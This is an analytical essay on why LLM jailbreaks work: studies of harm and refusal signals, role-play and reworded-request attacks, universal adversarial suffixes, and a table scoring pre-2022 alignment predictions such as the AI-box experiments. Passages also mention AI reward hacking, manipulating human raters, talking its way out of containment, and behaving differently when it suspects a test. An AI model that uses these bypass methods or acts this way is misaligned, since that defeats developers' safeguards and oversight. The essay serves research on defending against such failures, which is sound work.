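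With enough control over the input, an attacker can make almost any model produce almost anything. According to an estimate quoted in one online discussion, someone who can freely set the internal numbers representing a single input token can dictate about 124 tokens of output half the time. When an attacker has that much control, success is poor evidence about what the model learned from safety training. Because a simple trick takes little search to find, its success is better evidence about the training and weaker evidence of strong search.

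The dispute also concerns why today's models do so little damage. In *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, one participant doubts that the security mindset suits AI, and another replies that current systems are safe only because they are weak. The second participant has a point about misuse, since jailbroken chatbots did little harm in 2022 partly because they offered little that a search engine didn't.

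### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation makes a different prediction. If a jailbreak works by deceiving the model, the model shouldn't internally represent the request as harmful. If it works by switching the model to another character, the model should represent the request as harmful but not refuse it, and bringing back the Assistant character should bring back good behaviour. If the model learned to refuse only in response to narrow cues, it should fail to refuse harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises, whatever character it is playing. If developers did too little safety training, more of the same training should also make the model refuse requests in disguises that the training left out.

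Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured two signals in the internal activity of small open models, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. They found each signal by subtracting a model's average activity on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones, at slightly different points in the text. They then examined successful jailbreaks of three kinds:

| Prompt | Harm signal while reading | Refusal signal while reading | Harm signal while answering |
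|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Present | Present | Strong |
| Request addressed to a rule-breaking character | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Character jailbreaks and reworded requests therefore work differently. Reworded requests look most like deception, but only at first, because the harm signal returned while the model was answering and the model kept answering. Chua and colleagues conclude that models recognize harmful content as they write it. That conclusion may be too strong, because they found the later signal by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones. The signal could reflect the harmful words in the answer more than any recognition that they are harmful.

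Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, made a tighter comparison by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and putting both inside the same role-play. In successful jailbreaks, the model's activity still differed between the two requests while it read them, but the difference faded just before the answer began. When the researchers reversed selected changes the role-play had caused at that point, the model refused again. This supports Andreoletti's claim that models can register harm and still help, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a change of character or a poorly trained link between recognizing harm and refusing.

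Lu and colleagues' method could help separate those two explanations. Researchers could hold a model near the Assistant while attacking it with encoded or reworded requests, which don't assign it a character. If harmful answers fell as much as they did for character jailbreaks, losing the Assistant would be a general cause of jailbreaks. If they hardly fell, narrow cues would better explain why the encoded and reworded requests work.

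To test the role of effort, developers would have to train against some disguises and measure refusals on others. *HARC* does part of this by retraining models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, both when reading a request and when answering. Across four standard attacks, the average success rate fell by a factor of 4.67 on a Llama model and 4.75 on a Qwen model, and neither model refused more harmless requests than before. So at least some of the weakness came from how developers had trained these models, and better training could reduce it. But many published defences have done well against standard attacks and then failed against attacks adapted to them. If the retrained models also resisted new disguises from attackers who knew about the method, it would be hard to maintain that safety training can teach only narrow cues.

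## What did alignment writing before 2022 foresee about jailbreaks, and what did it miss?

Writers on AI risk had issued warnings for years before the first jailbreaks appeared, but their arguments are general enough that a believer can read almost any failure as confirmation. A harder test is to compare the jailbreaks with what particular texts predicted before 2022 about who would attack, how, and with what result.

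Hindsight can distort this comparison because, with so many warnings about AI, some will fit whatever happens. The alignment texts scored here were therefore chosen for their influence in the field. The machine-learning papers were chosen because what they describe resembles jailbreaks, so they show that the idea was available but not how often that field's predictions came true. Vague statements such as "Powerful AI will be hard to control" also deserve little credit, because they would fit a world full of jailbreaks or one with hardly any.

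### Letter, spirit and the AI box

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) criticized what he called the adversarial attitude. He wrote that people who imagine a rebellious AI add layers of safeguards against things that could happen only long after the AI had begun to go wrong. "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost," he wrote, arguing that designers should instead build an AI that wants what they want.

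The essay describes an instruction as a region in a space of possible interpretations. Interpretations in the middle of the region fit the instruction's letter and spirit, while those at the edge fit only its letter. Yudkowsky described how a resentful AI could choose an interpretation at the edge on purpose, like a djinn twisting a wish, and how a "golemic" one could do so because it doesn't understand what people meant.

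A jailbroken chatbot doesn't quite fit either description. It has no wishes of its own, as far as anyone can tell, and it can often state the rule it is breaking. It breaks the rule because a user has led it to do so.

Yudkowsky also listed film clichés about AI, including the idea that every AI, however primitive, understands natural language. Chatbots have since made this more or less true, which is why people with no technical skill can jailbreak them. He also warned that programmers could convince themselves that another mind would "find all sorts of exotic illogics plausible". The models that Ye and colleagues tested did comply when the excuse was the colour of the user's shirt. But the essay is about far more capable minds, and these remarks are not forecasts about jailbreaks. The success of layered defences also doesn't refute his remark about safeguards, which concerned an AI that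 no longer wanted to behave.

The AI-box experiments of 2002 come closer, because they tested whether an AI could talk its way past a guard. Some people had proposed keeping a powerful AI on a sealed computer that could only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would persuade someone to let it out, because "Humans are not secure." To test this, he played the AI in a private online chat while someone else played the gatekeeper, who could win by refusing to let him out for at least two hours. The first two gatekeepers would have received $10 and $20 for refusing, but both let him out.

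Yudkowsky later wrote, in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, that he had played three more games after people offered stakes in the thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two. The rules keep the conversations secret, so outsiders can't judge how he did it, and he called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Among later players, Tuxedage reported two wins after playing both parts, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another gatekeeper's defeat. Players with a surprising result are probably more likely to write about it.

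In a jailbreak, a human does the persuading and an AI is the gatekeeper, the reverse of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment. Jailbreaks are also easier, because a jailbreaker can usually start a fresh chat after every failure, while Yudkowsky had one conversation with a person who could remember everything he had tried. His rules also counted only a deliberate release. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question didn't count, but many jailbreaks rely on tricks of this kind.

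One idea does carry over to chatbots. When the gatekeepers said they couldn't imagine an argument that would persuade them, Yudkowsky replied that such a person's brain is "running a search that hasn't yet turned up a path". The same is true of a developer who can't think of a way past a chatbot's safeguards.

### Accidents rather than attacks

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned from hypothetical superintelligence to the machine learning of the day. They set out five research problems, illustrated with an office-cleaning robot that might, for example, cover up messes instead of cleaning them. All five concern accidents, which they define as harm that designers cause by mistake. Security and abuse appear only in a list of related topics, with one question each. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate* (2024) describes the paper as biased towards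 accidents, but notes that Amodei and colleagues acknowledged security as a closely related field.

Amodei and colleagues also thought that systems that only make recommendations "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", compared with machines that control industrial processes. This was reasonable in 2016, when their example was speech systems, but by 2025 Anthropic was offering bounties to people who could get its chatbot to help with weapons.

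Some of the paper's other passages fit jailbreaks well. It warned that a model may be wrong but highly confident when given unfamiliar inputs, and that a language model might produce offensive text it "confidently believes is non-problematic". Safety checks that rely on trained models "may fail silently and unpredictably" for the same reason. This is close to the mismatched generalization that *Jailbroken* described seven years later, in which a model refuses a plain request but answers an encoded one. But the unfamiliar inputs in the 2016 paper come from ordinary changes of setting, such as moving a robot from a factory to an office, and not from people searching for them.

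The paper does treat one relationship as adversarial, that between an AI and its reward. It suggested replacing a fixed reward with an agent that looks for cases where the AI scores well but a person would disapprove. Using several rewards might also help, unless some bad behaviour scored well on all of them. Developers have since faced both issues with jailbreaks, when they train models to find attacks and when they combine classifiers that can fail together. The paper also proposed planting "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that would reveal an AI trying to cheat, and warned that a capable AI might recognise them. The 2026 test in which Fable 5.2 took fewer shortcuts after a hint that it was in a benchmark may be an example.

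*Concrete Problems* also suggested that reward hacking in simple systems could be "corrected without too much harm as part of an iterative development process", but predicted worse trouble from agents that act over longer periods.

Other alignment writing of the period treated the AI as the manipulator. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017, based on a 2016 talk) imagined an AI that writes stories for a person to score. An AI much smarter than the person might manipulate or coerce them into giving a bad story a high score, and a less intelligent one might plagiarize. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compared a smarter-than-human AI to the human attacker in computer security, not to the system under attack.

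### Christiano on rare failures

Paul Christiano came closest among alignment researchers to predicting jailbreaks. In 2016 he argued that controlling an AI and securing it were basically the same problem, and that the technical issues "really will probably occur first in a security context". He thought any difference between an AI's values and people's would most likely cause trouble in a situation someone had designed to exploit it.

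This describes ChatGPT's first week fairly well. It fits other cases less well, since Bing Chat gave hostile replies without an attacker and reward hacking doesn't need one either.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, hoped the comparison with security did not literally mean that an AI would have to withstand deliberately chosen inputs. Dai knew of only two ways to secure a computer system, proving it secure or finding its flaws before the attacker did. The second couldn't work against an attacker even slightly smarter than the defenders. Christiano answered that adversarial training was the only serious candidate, perhaps combined with red teams and filters. Companies now defend chatbots with much the same combination.

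Another critic doubted that control problems would generally appear first as security problems. An AI might fail only when its input contained a certain password, which the AI could recognize but an outside attacker could not guess. Outsiders could then attack for years without exposing the problem.

Christiano also proposed measuring security by how hard it is to find an input that makes a system misbehave, rather than by what fraction of inputs do. AISI does this when it reports the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak. One of Christiano's examples of such an input was a "magic phrase" that makes a model fail whenever it appears, much like an adversarial suffix. Another was an argument that convinces the model when it shouldn't, although he had in mind arguments from minds more powerful than a human's.

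As a remedy, he proposed dividing each input among many copies of a model so that no copy saw the whole. Each round would ideally multiply the difficulty of an attack. He later added a note that the method couldn't work on its own.

In February 2018 Christiano explained why testing leaves some failures undiscovered. If the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, a tester who works through them in order finds 15 in a day, 23 in a year and 33 in a thousand years. He was thinking of failures that occur naturally, but the same arithmetic applies to members of the public looking for them. A million users who each try for about nine hours spend a thousand years in total, so they would find ten failures that a developer missed in a year of testing.

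A commenter added that adversarial training requires finding every way a system could fail, and that it would be very hard to know when you had found them all. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, similarly worried in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that a model could do well in training but still behave unacceptably on some input.

These are good predictions about average and worst cases, but Christiano was mainly interested in malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to something actively bad. It isn't obvious that a jailbreak is one, because even if the model's answer is intelligent and harmful, the purpose behind it is the user's. In an interview with Filan (December 2021), who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano defined alignment as an AI trying to do what you want. Whether a jailbroken model is aligned in this sense depends on whether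 "you" means the developer or the user, as in the later dispute between Marks and Belrose over control.

Redwood Research tested adversarial training shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), people attacked a classifier meant to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and Redwood retrained it on the attacks that worked. Attackers using a special tool needed 13 minutes to find a failure before the retraining and 26 minutes after it. One reader had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude. Redwood later wrote that its announcement had been "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results", in a note accompanying BlueDot Impact's audio version, *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*.

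The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano worked, has since discussed human attackers explicitly. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists reasons adversarial training can fail, including users who deliberately search for catastrophic inputs with more resources than the developer's red team had.

### Machine-learning research and Tay

Eight years before ChatGPT, machine-learning researchers outside the alignment field already knew of deliberate attacks on models and a partial defence against them. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that they could make a network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. These adversarial examples often fooled other networks too. A year later *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy,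 gave a quick way to make them using a network's gradients, and showed that training a network on them (adversarial training) made it more resistant.

The attacks are easy because they use the same calculation as training. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini says in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Training uses a gradient to find changes to the network that lower its error, and an attacker can use one to find changes to the input that raise the error.

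Attackers also adapted to defences. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recently published defences for image classifiers and found that seven worked by making gradients hard to use. Attacks designed to get around this broke six of the seven completely and one partly. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Carlini also worked on, reports similar results for 12 jailbreak and prompt-injection defences.

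That July, Justin Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, criticized the field's assumptions about attackers in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Most papers assumed that attackers had to start from a given image and change it imperceptibly. They argued that real attackers rarely face this restriction and will use any input that works. They were right about jailbreaks, which can be hundreds of words long and look nothing like ordinary messages.

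The closest technical forecast was the 2019 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, in which Eric Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find short strings of tokens that caused errors on almost any input. One such string made GPT-2 produce racist text even after harmless openings, and a string found on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on one about three times as large. Zou and colleagues' 2023 suffix search builds directly on this method. But GPT-2 had no safety training, so the triggers did not have to overcome refusals.

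Meanwhile, researchers at Facebook were paying people to attack chatbots by hand. In 2019 Emily Dinan and colleagues had crowdworkers write offensive messages that a classifier would mark as safe, retrained the classifier on them, and repeated the process. The following year Jing Xu and colleagues had people try to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. They trained a classifier on these conversations and used it to check both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies. Today's layered defences use the same basic arrangement on a much larger scale.

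Microsoft launched its chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Some told it to repeat what they said, and Tay also learned from its conversations. Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Tay was a cruder target than ChatGPT, since it had no training to refuse harmful requests. Still, anyone planning a public chatbot after 2016 had reason to expect that strangers would work together to make it misbehave and would succeed quickly.

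### The language assistants of 2021

By 2021 alignment researchers were working on language models, and security had become more central to their work. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists robustness as one of four main problems, alongside monitoring, alignment and the hazards of deployment. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both this paper and *Concrete Problems* (2016), and Steinhardt later co-wrote *Jailbroken*.

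Other work still focused on accidents. In March 2021, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind discussed deception and manipulation by language agents in *Alignment of Language Agents*, but attributed them to designers accidentally specifying the wrong goal.

That December Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic published *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which called for assistants that are helpful, honest and harmless. Such an assistant would politely refuse to help build a bomb, and ideally would recognize disguised attempts to get that help. The paper described the problem exactly, a year before ChatGPT, but it presented recognizing disguises as a goal and didn't predict how often they would work. Anthropic soon began to measure this. In August 2022 it released 38,961 attacks that people had made on its models, and reported that models trained with RLHF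 became harder to attack as they got larger.

### Scoring the predictions

| Claim | Source and date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one option leaves similar ones open | Arbital, by 2018 | Small rewordings revived jailbreaks that OpenAI had weakened | Right, but people did the searching |
| Good average behaviour can hide bad worst cases | Christiano, 2018 | Models that refused plain requests failed under repeated attack | Right |
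| Control problems will appear first as security problems | Christiano, 2016 | Jailbreaks came early, but some failures needed no attacker | Partly right |
| Attackers adapt to defences | Athalye and colleagues, 2018, from experiments on images | Adapted attacks beat most of 12 published defences | Right |
| Attackers won't limit themselves to subtle changes | Gilmer and colleagues, 2018 | Many jailbreaks are long and conspicuous | Right |
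| One string can subvert a language model on many inputs | Wallace and colleagues, 2019 | Universal suffixes worked on chatbots in 2023 | Right, though later models resist them better |
| Learned safety checks may fail silently | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Classifiers miss some attacks but stop most | Right, but easy to satisfy |
| Systems that only advise people can do little harm | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Companies now guard chatbots against helping with weapons | Overtaken |
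| An AI could talk a human into releasing it | Yudkowsky, 2002 | Humans talk AIs into answering | Not tested by jailbreaks |
| Safeguards won't save people from an AI that turns against them | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Layers slowed human attackers | Not tested by jailbreaks |

Alignment writers before 2022 largely foresaw how safeguards would fail, but not who would attack them. Their omissions should count against them less than wrong predictions would, because most of them were worried about AI more capable than people. They left out AI that a bored student could fool, but that doesn't mean they thought nobody would build it. Still, a reader who relied on *Creating Friendly AI* or the AI-box games would have prepared to protect people from a persuasive AI, and would have had little warning that people would persuade AI to ignore its safeguards.

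The older alignment texts also didn't single out play-acting as a way to bypass safeguards. Work on adversarial examples and universal triggers suggested that an attack would consist of noise or gibberish, found by someone with the model's weights. The first people to jailbreak ChatGPT instead asked it for a poem or a scene in a play.

A model that can state the rule it is breaking was less of a surprise. In 2013 Rob Bensinger argued in a LessWrong post, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, that an AI could understand human values well without being motivated by them. Alexander made a similar point about ChatGPT in 2022. But the AI Bensinger described ignores people's wishes because it has a goal of its own, whereas the chatbot stops following the rule when someone rephrases the question.

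The long series of minor failures and repairs fits *Concrete Problems* better than it fits Yudkowsky's stories. In Arbital's story of the happiness-maximizing AI, the patching ends when nobody can edit the AI any more. Chatbot developers have been patching their models for four years so far and can still retrain them.

Classifiers are the hardest case to judge. The alignment texts of 2001 and 2016 gave little reason to expect that a second AI model could block most attacks with tolerable drawbacks, but Christiano had mentioned filters by 2016 and Facebook's researchers had built one by 2020. In August 2022, in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler discussed Redwood's filter with Filan as a step towards systems that never fail catastrophically. None of these sources predicted how hard attackers would have to work to get past a well-made classifier.

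After ChatGPT's release, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) combined the research on adversarial examples with the alignment arguments. It argued that resistance to attack might keep lagging behind average ability. Like Pope, it held that an AI with good goals need not be dangerous just because people can exploit it. It was more worried about the helper models that train or supervise a more powerful system, because that system might search for their mistakes, as evaluation-child searches for his mother's. It pointed out that ordinary training could do the searching, so the attacker might not even be clever.
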